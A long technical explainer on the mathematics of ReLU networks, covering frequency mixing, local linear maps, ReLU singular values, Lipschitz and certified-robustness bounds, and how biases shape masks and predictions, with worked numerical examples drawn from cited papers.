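A convolution only rescales the Fourier waves in its input, but a ReLU creates new ones. Mallat, Zhang and Rochette (2018), in *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate the exact Fourier coefficients of a rectified cosine, which give

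ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/(3π)) cos 2θ − (2/(15π)) cos 4θ + ⋯

Applying ReLU to a sine wave of amplitude 1 halves the amplitude at the original frequency and adds a constant of 0.318, a wave of amplitude 0.212 at twice the frequency, and weaker waves at higher even multiples. The output has half the energy (mean squared value) of the input. Of this energy, 50% is at the original frequency, 41% in the constant, 9% at twice the frequency and less than 0.5% in the remaining waves.

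*Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) states that mixing requires the ReLU's input to take both signs. Mallat and colleagues point out that if a filter averages an image whose pixels are all positive, its output is also positive and the ReLU changes nothing. Filters that respond to edges or stripes produce both signs, so the ReLU sets the negative part of their output to zero.

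With several waves in the input, the ReLU also creates combinations of them. Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *DC is all you need*, start from the identity

ReLU(x) = ½x + ½√(x²).

ReLU(x) can be written as x/2 + √(x²)/2, and the second term introduces new frequencies. If x is a sum of cosines with frequencies f1, f2, …, then x² contains the frequencies 2fi, fi + fj and fi − fj. For example, squaring the sum of two waves with 5 and 7 cycles produces waves with 2, 10, 12 and 14 cycles. The square root adds further combinations. Kechris and colleagues expand the root as a power series and argue that its terms shrink exponentially. The exact coefficients of a rectified cosine shrink more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/k² at k times the original frequency, because the series converges exponentially only if x² stays away from zero, and a wave that changes sign passes through zero twice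 per cycle. Their practical conclusion, that a single ReLU puts little energy into very high frequencies, still holds.

When ReLU creates frequencies above a pixel grid's limit, they fold back to lower ones. In an example from *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020), where the limit is 50, rectifying a wave with 40 cycles creates one with 80, which appears on the grid as a wave with 20. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2022), in *Spectral Neural Operators*, calculate this error for the fastest wave on a grid with an odd number of points and find that the components above the limit have 0.31 times the norm of the whole rectified wave. On four pixels, all the new waves created from (1, −1, 1, −1) fold onto the constant component and raise it from 0.318 to 0.5.

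Whether the new frequencies remain depends on the convolutions that follow. A second ReLU directly after the first has no effect, because its input has no negative values. Kechris and colleagues compared two toy networks that apply the same filter in every layer. When the filter took differences between neighbouring samples, the signal spread over the whole frequency range. When it took a moving average, each layer removed most of the high frequencies that the previous ReLU had created. They also found that, in a trained convolutional network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor, the signals after the first three convolutions contained a constant and multiples of the heart rate. Average pooling then removed the high multiples but kept the constant.

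The constant matters most for classifiers that end by averaging each channel, because averaging removes the waves and leaves only the constant. If a filter has gain b for a cosine of amplitude 1, the mean after the ReLU is b/π. The gain varies with frequency, so the average still depends on which wave was present. Kechris and colleagues demonstrated this with one random two-weight filter, a ReLU and an average. Without any training, the output separated waves of about 3, 5 and 10 hertz.

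They also report that a network without ReLUs learned this task more easily once they added a constant to each input by hand. That result is weak evidence about ReLU, because the constants were 1, 2 and 3 for classes 1, 2 and 3, which revealed each input's class to the network.

An adversarial wave differs from these examples because it is faint and added to an image. The image therefore determines the mask almost alone, and the ReLU multiplies the wave by that mask. If a fraction p of a channel's units are on, in a pattern unrelated to the wave, the wave keeps a fraction p of its amplitude at its own frequency. With half the units on, a quarter of the wave's energy stays at that frequency, another quarter scatters over other frequencies, and the remaining half is lost. If all units are on, the wave passes unchanged, and the linear argument holds for that layer.

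Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested how much activation functions contribute to the output spectrum of trained decoders, the parts of image generators that turn a compressed code into pixels. Generated images have a small rise in power at the highest frequencies, which real photographs lack. In Stable Diffusion's decoder, the rise was 0.12 on a base-10 logarithmic scale with noise as input and 0.14 with photographs as input. Removing the activation functions while keeping the trained weights reduced these values to 0.01 and 0.00. Replacing the original smooth activation function with ReLU made the rise larger.

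Random weights reduced the rise to 0.04 and 0.06, so the convolutions also contribute. Eight other decoders and tokenizers behaved similarly. Removing the activation functions from a trained network disrupts much more than its highest frequencies, but the experiment shows that a linear version of the same weights can completely miss a feature of the real output. The experiment did not measure the effect on classifiers.

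### Extracting the linear map for one image

Since the masks are known once a network has processed an image, an analyst can hold them fixed and study the resulting linear map directly. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues, in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, built a tool for this called LinearScope. It runs two inputs through the network together. The first is the image x0, which sets the masks. The second is a probe x1, which passes through the same convolutions and masks without changing them. The output for the probe is

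F(x0)x1 + r(x0),

where F(x0) is a matrix and r(x0) collects the effect of the biases.

A probe of zeros gives r(x0). Setting a single pixel of the probe to 1 and subtracting r(x0) from the output gives one column of F(x0). For a network that maps a 224-by-224 colour image to another of the same size, the full matrix would have about 23 billion entries. LinearScope avoids storing it by using the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random probe by F and then by Fᵀ. The probe turns towards the direction with the largest singular value, and subtracting that direction's contribution lets the method find the next one.

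Navarrete Michelini and colleagues applied the method to EDSR, a network that enlarges images. A classical linear enlarger treats every position alike, and its singular directions are waves that extend over the whole image. EDSR's leading input directions were localised, rapidly oscillating patterns, and the corresponding outputs were recognisable pieces of the picture, such as an eye or a nose. Directions with smaller singular values covered larger areas. As in the four-pixel example, the image determines where the sensitive directions lie.

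For ReLU and max-pooling, the map with fixed masks equals the Jacobian wherever the Jacobian exists, so its singular values measure sensitivity to small perturbations. This is not true of smooth activation functions. Swish, for example, multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. Holding that number fixed at its value for z = 2 gives a slope of 0.88, but the true slope is 1.09.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) fixes such factors in language models, including those in the attention and normalisation layers. The resulting matrices reproduce a model's output with a relative error of about one in a million, but only at the input for which Golden computed them. They describe how the model produced that output, but can give the wrong answer about a nearby input.

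Image denoisers show the same dependence on the image as EDSR. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed all the additive constants from several denoising networks, so that the output is exactly the Jacobian times the input. Each row of the Jacobian then contains the weights the network uses to average the noisy pixels into one denoised pixel. The weights spread over uniform areas but stopped at edges, whereas the classical Wiener filter uses the same weights everywhere. For ten noisy images, most of the Jacobian's singular values were close to zero, and the output directions with larger singular values resembled features of the clean image. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes the eigenvectors of a denoiser's Jacobian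 as a basis that adapts to the image. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) extends the interpretation of Jacobian rows as filters to transformers.

This evidence comes from networks whose output is an image. The Jacobian of a classifier with 1,000 classes has at most 1,000 non-zero singular values, and the classifier's sensitive directions need not look like parts of the image, but the Jacobian still changes with the mask. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) demonstrates this for small classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, with four layers of 32 units. Adding random noise to a test image changed which units were on, so each image had a distribution of singular values.

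### Shared directions without a shared Jacobian

Different Jacobians do not rule out a perturbation that works on many images. For a small perturbation δ, the mean squared change in the output over a collection of images is

δᵀ M δ, where M is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x).

The best shared direction is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. In a network with stride 1 and wrap-around padding, shifting an image shifts all its masks and sensitive directions by the same amount. If every shifted copy of an image is equally likely, shifting all positions together leaves M unchanged, and its eigenvectors can again be chosen as single Fourier waves combined with channel weights. This argument holds with every ReLU in place and does not need the global linear model.

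In the four-pixel example, averaging over all four positions of the bright patch gives M = ½AᵀA. The best shared direction is the alternating wave, which has a gain of 2.83 at every position, but the best direction for any single position is a mixture of waves with a gain of 3.16. This gap can be much larger in deeper networks. The masks also affect how much each wave contributes to M, so the strongest wave may not be the one the global linear model predicts.

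Real networks and photographs meet the conditions only roughly. Strides break the symmetry unless the shift is a multiple of the total stride, and photographs have skies at the top more often than at the bottom. Even so, Fourier waves could be effective universal perturbations in a network for which the global linear model is badly wrong. The success of Tsuzuku and Sato's attack is therefore weak evidence that the network behaves like a single matrix.

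## Do only inputs aligned with the largest singular directions survive?

Inputs do not have to align with the largest singular directions to survive many layers. The argument that they do starts from the fact that a ReLU never moves two inputs further apart. Each mask deletes part of the matrix's output, so the ReLUs might seem to damp all inputs except those that the matrices amplify strongly. If they did, an attacker could find the surviving directions from the weights alone, and the linear analysis might still be useful.

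The claim is also vague. It could be about the signal, meaning the layer's output for an input x, or about a perturbation, meaning the change in that output when x becomes x + δ. The damping could happen in one layer or build up over many layers. Damping also has to be measured against a baseline, because a network can amplify perturbations less than the product bound allows but more than the global linear model predicts. The best evidence for damping either concerns signals in a single layer or uses the product bound as its baseline, whereas an attacker cares about perturbations of a deep network.

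### What a single ReLU layer removes

To prove that ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, take s ≥ t. If both are positive, ReLU(s) − ReLU(t) = s − t. If neither is positive, the difference is 0. If only s is positive, the difference is s, which is at most s − t because t is zero or negative. Squaring these differences and adding them up over all the units gives

‖ReLU(Ax + b) − ReLU(Ay + b)‖ ≤ ‖A(x − y)‖

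for any two inputs x and y. A ReLU layer therefore never separates two inputs by more than its matrix would alone. The inequality does not say which differences shrink.

A ReLU layer with the matrix A = diag(3, 1) and no bias has singular directions e1 = (1, 0), with singular value 3, and e2 = (0, 1), with singular value 1. The input −e1 lies along the top singular direction, but the matrix maps it to (−3, 0), which the ReLU sets to zero. The input e2 lies along the weaker direction and passes through the layer unchanged.

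The sign matters to the ReLU but not to the singular value decomposition. If a matrix stretches v by σ, it also stretches −v by σ. For any vector z, ReLU(z) keeps the positive entries and ReLU(−z) keeps the negative ones, so

‖ReLU(z)‖² + ‖ReLU(−z)‖² = ‖z‖².

Averaged over an input x and its negative, a ReLU layer without a bias keeps exactly half of the squared length of Ax. This holds for every direction of x, so the ReLU does not keep a larger share for directions with large singular values. Inputs along the leading singular directions tend to produce longer outputs, but only because the matrix A stretches them more.

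Convolutions behave in the same way. On four pixels arranged in a circle, the filter (−1, 3, −1) has its largest gain, 5, for the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) and its smallest gain, 1, for the constant wave (1, 1, 1, 1). The ReLU turns the alternating wave's output (5, −5, 5, −5) into (5, 0, 5, 0), which halves its squared length, but leaves the constant wave's output (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged.

Whether a small perturbation survives the ReLU depends on the image it is added to. In the layer with A = diag(3, 1), the image (1, 1) turns both units on, so a change of −0.1 along e1 changes the first unit's output by −0.3. The ReLU passes this change in full, although it outputs zero when −e1 is itself the input. At the image (−1, 1), the first unit is off, so small changes along e1 have no effect, while changes along e2 still have a gain of 1.

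### ReLU singular values

Dittmer and colleagues put the idea of damping into a precise form. They start from a standard fact about ordinary singular values: σk is the smallest worst-case error, over inputs of length at most 1, with which a matrix L of rank k or less can imitate A. They number the singular values from 0, so σ0 is the largest. The ReLU singular value has the same definition, except that both matrices are inside a ReLU:

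sk = min over L of rank ≤ k, of the max over ‖x‖ ≤ 1, of ‖ReLU(Ax) − ReLU(Lx)‖.

To prove that sk ≤ σk, let L be the best rank-k approximation of A. ReLU does not increase distances, so the error after the ReLU is at most ‖(A − L)x‖, which is at most σk.

For k = 0, L has to be the zero matrix, so s0 is the length of the longest output that an input of length 1 can produce. With the filter (−1, 2, −1) on four pixels, σ0 is 4 and s0 is 2.83, or about 0.71σ0. No ReLU layer without a bias can have a lower ratio of s0 to σ0. If v is a unit input along the top singular direction, ReLU keeps at least half of the output's squared length for either v or −v, so s0 is never below σ0/√2.

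Dittmer and colleagues estimated upper bounds on the sk of random 4-by-4 layers. They used gradient descent to train a matrix of rank k to imitate each layer on a sample of inputs of length 1, then recorded the largest error in the sample. The estimates were well below the ordinary singular values, especially for small k. They concluded that a ReLU layer acts like a map with "smaller and fewer significant singular values". The estimates are approximate because a sample can miss the worst input, and dense sampling is impossible in high dimensions.

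These numbers describe signals and do not limit the gain of a perturbation. At the image (1, 1, 0, 0), the four-pixel layer has a local gain of 3.16, above s0 = 2.83. A ReLU blocks every negative entry in a signal, but it passes the negative parts of a perturbation when they lower a unit's value without switching the unit off.

For layers with biases, Dittmer and colleagues replaced the inputs of length 1 with real data. They trained two classifiers with three hidden layers each, one on the astronomical data set HTRU2 and one on MNIST's handwritten digits. In both, the estimated bounds rose from each hidden layer to the next and were mostly larger for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified ones. The rise doesn't show that the layers amplify the signal, because the inputs to later layers had already passed through the earlier ones and could be longer, but it also doesn't support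 the idea that the signal fades with depth.

Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, object that ReLU singular values do not show how many dimensions a layer's outputs fill. For a matrix, the number of non-zero singular values equals that number of dimensions. A ReLU layer with two inputs has at most two non-zero ReLU singular values, but its outputs can fill many more than two dimensions. For example, if four units compute ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2), ReLU(−x1) and ReLU(−x2), the inputs e1, e2, −e1 and −e2 each switch on a different unit, so the four outputs are perpendicular and fill four dimensions.

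Nachum and colleagues prove a general version for random weights. If no two of n inputs lie on the same line through the origin, a ReLU layer with enough units almost certainly maps them to n linearly independent outputs. The layer can therefore increase the number of independent directions in the data.

The objection shows that the sk cannot be used to count the directions in a layer's output, but it does not affect the inequality sk ≤ σk, which compares one ReLU layer with another of lower rank. The additional dimensions appear only across inputs with different masks. Near a single image the mask is fixed, so small perturbations of that image span no more dimensions than they would without the ReLU.

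### Why deep networks stay below the product bound

Over several layers, there is a better argument for damping, because a network reaches the product bound only if the directions that neighbouring layers stretch most line up. Suppose a perturbation leaves the first matrix along its top output direction u, and v is the second layer's top singular direction. If the largest singular value of each matrix is much larger than all the others, the two layers multiply the perturbation by the product of those singular values and by the overlap

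|Σ di ui vi|,

where di is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. The overlap is 1 if u and v are the same and every unit with a non-zero entry is on.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated the overlap for independent random directions. The best mask turns on only the units where ui and vi have the same sign, or only those where the signs differ. For a large number of units n, each entry behaves like a standard normal variable divided by √n. The overlap then approaches the mean of max(0, UV) for two independent standard normal variables U and V:

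½ · E|U| · E|V| = ½ · (2/π) = 1/π.

Even the best mask therefore loses a factor of π at each activation layer. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers between them, so its largest gain is about π⁴ ≈ 97 times smaller than the product bound.

This is the most favourable case. Theorem 3 in the same paper also covers matrices whose second singular value is not negligible. If the second singular value is r times the first in both layers, the theorem guarantees a factor of at most

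√((1 − 2r)c² + 2r + r²)

for the activation layer between them, where c is the best overlap. With c = 1/π, the factor is 0.32 for r = 0, 0.54 for r = 0.1 and 0.85 for r = 0.3. Above r = 0.41 it exceeds 1, and the theorem promises no improvement on the product bound. Convolutions with small filters are usually far above this limit, because they amplify neighbouring frequencies almost equally. For the filter (−1, 2, −1) on 224 pixels, r is 0.9998. Scaman and Virmaux themselves caution that the singular directions of trained layers are not independent and that r may not be small.

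They also turned the idea into an algorithm called SeqLip. It divides the network into pairs of neighbouring matrices, searches for the mask between each pair that allows the most amplification, and multiplies the results. They tested it on small fully connected networks with 20 units per layer and only two inputs, few enough for a search over a grid of points to come close to the network's actual largest gain.

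| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Largest gain found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound grew almost 600-fold between 4 and 10 layers, but the largest observed gain less than tripled. At 10 layers, the bound was over a thousand times too high. SeqLip lowered the bound by a factor of 7.8. If it had lowered the bound by a factor of π for every activation layer, the total reduction would have been a factor of about 30,000.

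For a 10-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, SeqLip lowered the upper bound from 4.5 million to 820,000, a factor of about 1.2 per activation layer. A random search found a gain of at most 108. The true maximum could be anywhere between 108 and 820,000, though Scaman and Virmaux think the search result is probably too low. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, they could only lower the upper bound from 36 million to about 5.5 million.

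Two matrices whose singular directions do not match stay below the product bound even with no activation function between them, so these gaps do not measure how much the ReLUs damp the signal. To isolate the effect of the ReLUs, one has to compare the real network with the product of its matrices.

### ReLUs can raise the gain above the linear product

A ReLU layer can lower the gain relative to the product bound but raise it relative to the linear product. Without a mask, the overlap of two independent random directions is |Σ uᵢvᵢ|. Its positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving a typical value of 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 units. The best mask removes the terms of one sign and raises the overlap to about 0.32. The gain can then be about three times the linear product, although it is a factor of π below the product bound. With 10,000 units, the typical linear overlap is 0.01, and the best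 mask raises it 32-fold.

If a mask is unrelated to the two directions and turns off a random half of the units, the typical overlap falls from 1/√n to 0.71/√n, so the ReLU damps the perturbation relative to the linear product. The best mask raises the gain instead. An attacker would prefer that mask but has to start from the mask of a given image.

A convolutional stack can have such an amplifying mask. Without activation functions, the four-pixel stack of the filters (−1, 2, −1) and (1, 2, 1) has a largest gain of 4 and removes the alternating wave. With a ReLU between the two filters, the image (1, −1, 1, −1) produces (4, −4, 4, −4) after the first filter, so the first and third units are on. A small alternating perturbation t(1, −1, 1, −1) becomes 4t(1, −1, 1, −1) after the first filter, 4t(1, 0, 1, 0) after the mask, and 8t(1, 1, 1, 1) after the second filter. Its gain is 8, twice the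 largest gain in the global linear model.

The real network's largest gain can be higher or lower than the linear model's, as three networks with two hidden units show. The table gives the largest gain for each.

| Network | Linear product | Real network | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

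The last network computes x, so its gain is 1 everywhere. The linear model gives x + x = 2x because it treats both units as on, but no input turns both on.

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, put these quantities in order. They prove that

linear product ≤ best mask ≤ averaged bound ≤ product bound,

where each term is a largest gain or a limit on it. The first inequality holds because the mask with every unit on is one of the candidates. The best mask is a valid upper limit for the real network, but it may be one that no input produces, as in the last row of the table. The real network can therefore still have a smaller gain than the linear product.

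Combettes and Pesquet compared the quantities for 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. The linear product averaged 0.37 of the product bound, the best mask 0.45 and the averaged bound 0.67. The best mask was only about a fifth above the linear product in these small networks. The theory for random directions predicts a larger gap in wider layers when one singular value dominates.

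If all the weights are zero or positive and there are no biases, the network's largest gain equals that of the linear product. Switching a unit off can only remove positive contributions, so the best mask has every unit on, and any input with positive entries produces this mask or one with the same effect. Trained convolutions rarely meet the condition on the weights, because a filter that detects edges needs both positive and negative weights.

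### Depth and the size of the weights

When layers share their singular directions, repeated multiplication favours the leading ones, with or without ReLUs. If ten layers all have the matrix diag(3, 1) and the input is positive, the first entry grows by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and the second stays the same. The ReLUs have no effect because all the units stay on. Adversarial perturbations of trained networks could therefore line up with leading singular directions without any selective damping.

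Whether the signal as a whole fades depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose every layer has n units and independent random weights with mean zero and variance c/n. On average, each matrix multiplies the squared length of the signal by c, and the ReLU then halves it. With c = 1, the signal shrinks to about a thousandth of its original length after 20 layers. With c = 2, its squared length stays the same on average, which is why He initialisation, a standard way to choose a ReLU network's starting weights, uses that value. Small perturbations behave in the same way, so the ReLUs do not make them fade relative to the signal.

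*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) proves that the largest gain of a random ReLU network is at least of the order of √d, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the number of layers. An earlier lower bound, based on the gradient at one fixed input, shrank exponentially with depth.

Damping is unavoidable when the weights cannot grow to compensate for it. Some defences cap the largest singular value of every weight matrix at 1, which guarantees that the whole network has a gain of at most 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if such a network has a single output and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it must be a linear function. The theorem covers ReLU and every other activation function that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1.

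During backpropagation, the ReLU mask zeroes the gradient entry of each switched-off unit. This shortens the gradient unless the entry was already zero, and matrices with singular values of at most 1 cannot lengthen it again. The gradient keeps its full length only if every unit that affects the output is on, and then the network is linear. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, and its two matrices each have a singular value of √2. Scaling both singular values down to 1 halves the output to |x|/2.

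Anil and colleagues measured this damping on MNIST with networks whose weights limited the gain to 10. The largest gain of the ReLU network at the training images was closer to 8. Without a limit, almost no unit was on for more than 40% of the training images. Under the strictest limits, about 10% of the units were on for every image. These units acted linearly, so training had reduced the damping by making the network more linear.

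GroupSort, an alternative to ReLU, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. Sorting only rearranges the entries of a small perturbation, so its length doesn't change. The function is still non-linear because the order depends on the input. On a test that requires a slope of 1 almost everywhere and has a best possible score of 1, ReLU networks scored between 0.46 and 0.60, while networks that sorted the whole layer scored 1.00. ReLU and similar functions therefore shorten gradients, but non-linear functions in general do not have to.

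### Guaranteed bounds that keep the ReLUs

The linear product can be lower than the real network's gain, so it cannot guarantee robustness. The product bound is often too high to be useful, but several methods give tighter bounds by using known properties of the ReLU.

The averaged bound of Combettes and Pesquet starts from the identity ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. In terms of masks, D = ½(I + S), where S is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. For two layers,

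W2DW1 = ½W2W1 + ½W2SW1.

The first term is half the linear product. The second has a gain of at most half the product bound, because S does not change lengths. The averaged bound is therefore the mean of the linear product's gain and the product bound. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is the exact gain.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses the averaged bound and weights each unit separately when measuring the size of a layer's output. In the paper's small example, the linear product is 2 and the product bound is 10. The averaged bound is 6, and the unit weights lower it to 4. With m matrices, the averaged bound has 2^(m−1) terms, one of which is the full product bound, so averaging can lower the product bound by at most a factor of 2^(m−1), which is 16 for five layers.

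LipSDP, one of the methods that Luo and colleagues review, uses a slope constraint. When the input of a ReLU changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δy between 0 and Δz, so

Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies this inequality by a non-negative number λi for each unit i and adds the results. For a network with one hidden layer, it then looks for the smallest t such that

‖W2Δy‖² − t‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ λi Δyi(Δzi − Δyi) ≤ 0

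for all Δx and Δy, where Δz = W1Δx. Since the sum cannot be negative for a real ReLU network, ‖W2Δy‖² is at most t‖Δx‖², and the gain is at most √t. Finding the best λi and t is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve, although the cost rises quickly with the size of the network.

For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), setting both λi to 1 gives t = 1, again the exact answer. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the best choice is λi = 2, which gives t = 4 and a bound of 2, although the true gain is 1. The constraints apply to each unit separately and do not encode that the two units are never on together. However, the program does not include biases, so its bound must hold for any biases. In ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), both units are on for x between −1 and 1, and the gain there is 2.

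Limits for the neighbourhood of one image can be much tighter, because most masks cannot occur there. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, first calculate a range [l, u] for the input of each unit over all allowed perturbations. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. For the remaining units, their method Fast-Lin places the ReLU between two parallel lines:

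u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Replacing each uncertain ReLU with one of these lines gives two affine functions that enclose the network's output, so this linear analysis has a guaranteed error bound.

Take f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) at the point (2, 1), where f = 2, and let each input change by at most 1. The first unit's input ranges from 1 to 5, so this unit is always on. The second unit's input ranges from −1 to 3, so the slope of its two lines is 3/4. Substituting them gives

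0.25x1 + 1.75x2 − 0.75 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.25x1 + 1.75x2.

Over all allowed inputs, f therefore lies between −0.5 and 4.25, and its exact range is 0 to 4. The product bound of 2 and the largest perturbation length of √2 give the wider range −0.83 to 4.83. If each input may change by at most 0.5, the second unit's input never falls below 0, and Fast-Lin returns the exact affine function 2x2.

In small networks, Weng and colleagues could rule out adversarial examples within a third to a half of the exact distance to the nearest one. Their methods ran over 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, a program that finds the exact distance. They also handled networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core. In deep networks, the product bound could rule out adversarial examples only within distances close to zero.

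Computing the largest gain exactly is possible but slow. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. LipMIP, which Luo and colleagues also describe, solves an integer program over the masks that inputs in a bounded region can produce. It gives the exact constant when changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values or by the largest absolute value. Luo and colleagues judge that LipSDP and LipMIP give much stronger guarantees than the product bound but need much more computation. Fast-Lin needs less computation, but its guarantee weakens as the allowed perturbation grows, because more units become uncertain and the errors of their linear bounds accumulate from layer to layer.

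## Biases: the difference between linear and affine

A layer with a bias, f(x) = Wx + b, is affine and fails both tests of linearity. f(x + y) should equal f(x) + f(y), a property called superposition, but the first contains b once and the second contains it twice. Doubling the input should double the output, but f(2x) contains b once and 2f(x) contains it twice.

This does not matter for perturbations, because the constant cancels in f(x + δ) − f(x). The same is true of a stack of affine layers without activation functions:

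W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = W2W1x + (W2b1 + b2).

All the biases collect into one constant, so the singular values and directions of W2W1 describe the response to every perturbation exactly.

However, the bias affects whether that response changes the predicted class. If the sign of w·x + b decides the class, an attacker has to move the image by |w·x + b|/‖w‖. The bias changes this distance but not the best direction.

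### How biases choose the mask

In a network with ReLUs, a bias also affects the response itself, because a unit with weights w is on only when w·x > −b. Suppose the hidden layer of the example network has the bias (0, 2):

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 2).

The table compares this bias with three others at the input (1, 2). The last column is the change in the output for the perturbation (0.3, 0.4).

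| Bias | Hidden values before ReLU | Mask | Jacobian | Output | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0.5) | (3, −0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.7 |
| (0, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.8 |
| (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The bias of 0.5 is too small to switch the second unit on, so it has no effect here. The bias of 2 switches it on and returns the Jacobian to (0, 2), the matrix of the global linear model. That model correctly predicts that the perturbation changes the output by 0.8, but its predicted output of 4 is wrong. If the sign of the output decides the class, the nearest point where the class can change is 2 away from (1, 2) without the bias and 1 away with it.

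In this small network, the bias (0, 2) only moves the linear regions. They meet at (−1, 1) instead of the origin, and the four Jacobians stay the same. In general, biases can also create masks that no input would produce without them, as in ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x).

In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) gave networks with one hidden layer random, frozen weights and trained only the hidden biases. They proved that, with high probability, a wide enough ReLU network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The proof uses the fact that a very wide random layer almost certainly contains units whose weights are close to those of any given smaller network, and that low biases can mask all the other units by switching them off.

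In one experiment, seven networks shared the same random weights, with 32,000 hidden units, and each had its own biases trained for a different image classification task. On most tasks, accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size. The seven networks have the same global linear model and the same product bound, since neither depends on the biases. An analyst with only the weight matrices could not tell the network that recognises handwritten digits from the one that recognises clothing.

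Williams and colleagues also compared training biases with a cruder method, learning which hidden units to delete for all images. With 10,000 units, training the biases gave 93.4% accuracy on MNIST's test digits, and learning deletions gave 91.9%. They then trained the biases of a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden values back into itself, to generate a cosine wave. The Jacobian developed pairs of large complex eigenvalues, which produce oscillations, although the weight matrix stayed fixed. Frozen random weights are an extreme case, and biases probably contribute less in a network that also learns its weights.

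### How an offset changes the waves that pass a ReLU

For striped patterns, the effect of a bias has an exact formula. Suppose a convolution produces the wave cos θ and the layer adds a constant offset c before the ReLU. The ReLU is on where cos θ > −c, which for c between −1 and 1 means θ between −φ and φ, with φ = arccos(−c). The amplitude that remains at the wave's own frequency is

(1/π) ∫ (c + cos θ) cos θ dθ = (2c sin φ + φ + sin φ cos φ)/π,

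where the integral runs from −φ to φ. Since c = −cos φ, this simplifies to

(φ − sin φ cos φ)/π.

| Offset c | φ | Units on | Share of the wave's amplitude kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0° | 0% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 60° | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 90° | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 67% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 180° | 100% | 1 |

With no offset, the formula gives the factor of ½ in the series for a rectified cosine. With an offset of 1 or more, the ReLU's input is never negative, so the layer is exactly affine for this wave. With an offset of −1 or less, the input is never positive and the output is always zero.

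For a wave of amplitude a and a bias b, the offset in the formula is c = b/a, so the share depends on the image's contrast. With a bias of −0.5, a wave of amplitude 1 leaves the ReLU with amplitude 0.20 at its own frequency. Doubling the input amplitude raises this to 0.69, about three and a half times as much. The ReLU completely removes a wave of amplitude 0.5 or less.

When a faint adversarial wave is unrelated to the ReLU mask, the share of it that passes through equals the fraction of units that are on. A positive bias turns more units on, so it also lets more of this wave through. Tsuzuku and Sato's linear argument is therefore most accurate in channels with large positive offsets, including any shift that a normalisation layer adds.

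### How much of a prediction comes from the biases

On each linear region, the output of a ReLU network is

f(x) = J(x)x + β(x),

where the constant β(x) collects the effect of all the biases. In the example network with bias (0, 2), J(x)x is 4 at the input (1, 2) and β(x) is −2. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) gives a formula for β: multiply each bias by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias, and add up the results.

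Gradient-based explanations of a prediction usually ignore β, as *Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019) points out. However, β can be a large part of the output. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the bias term alone gave over 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1%. The contribution of β varies between networks. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), the bias term accounted for most of the difference between two class scores in models with batch normalisation, but did not seem decisive in a model with layer normalisation, which rescales each input by its own statistics.

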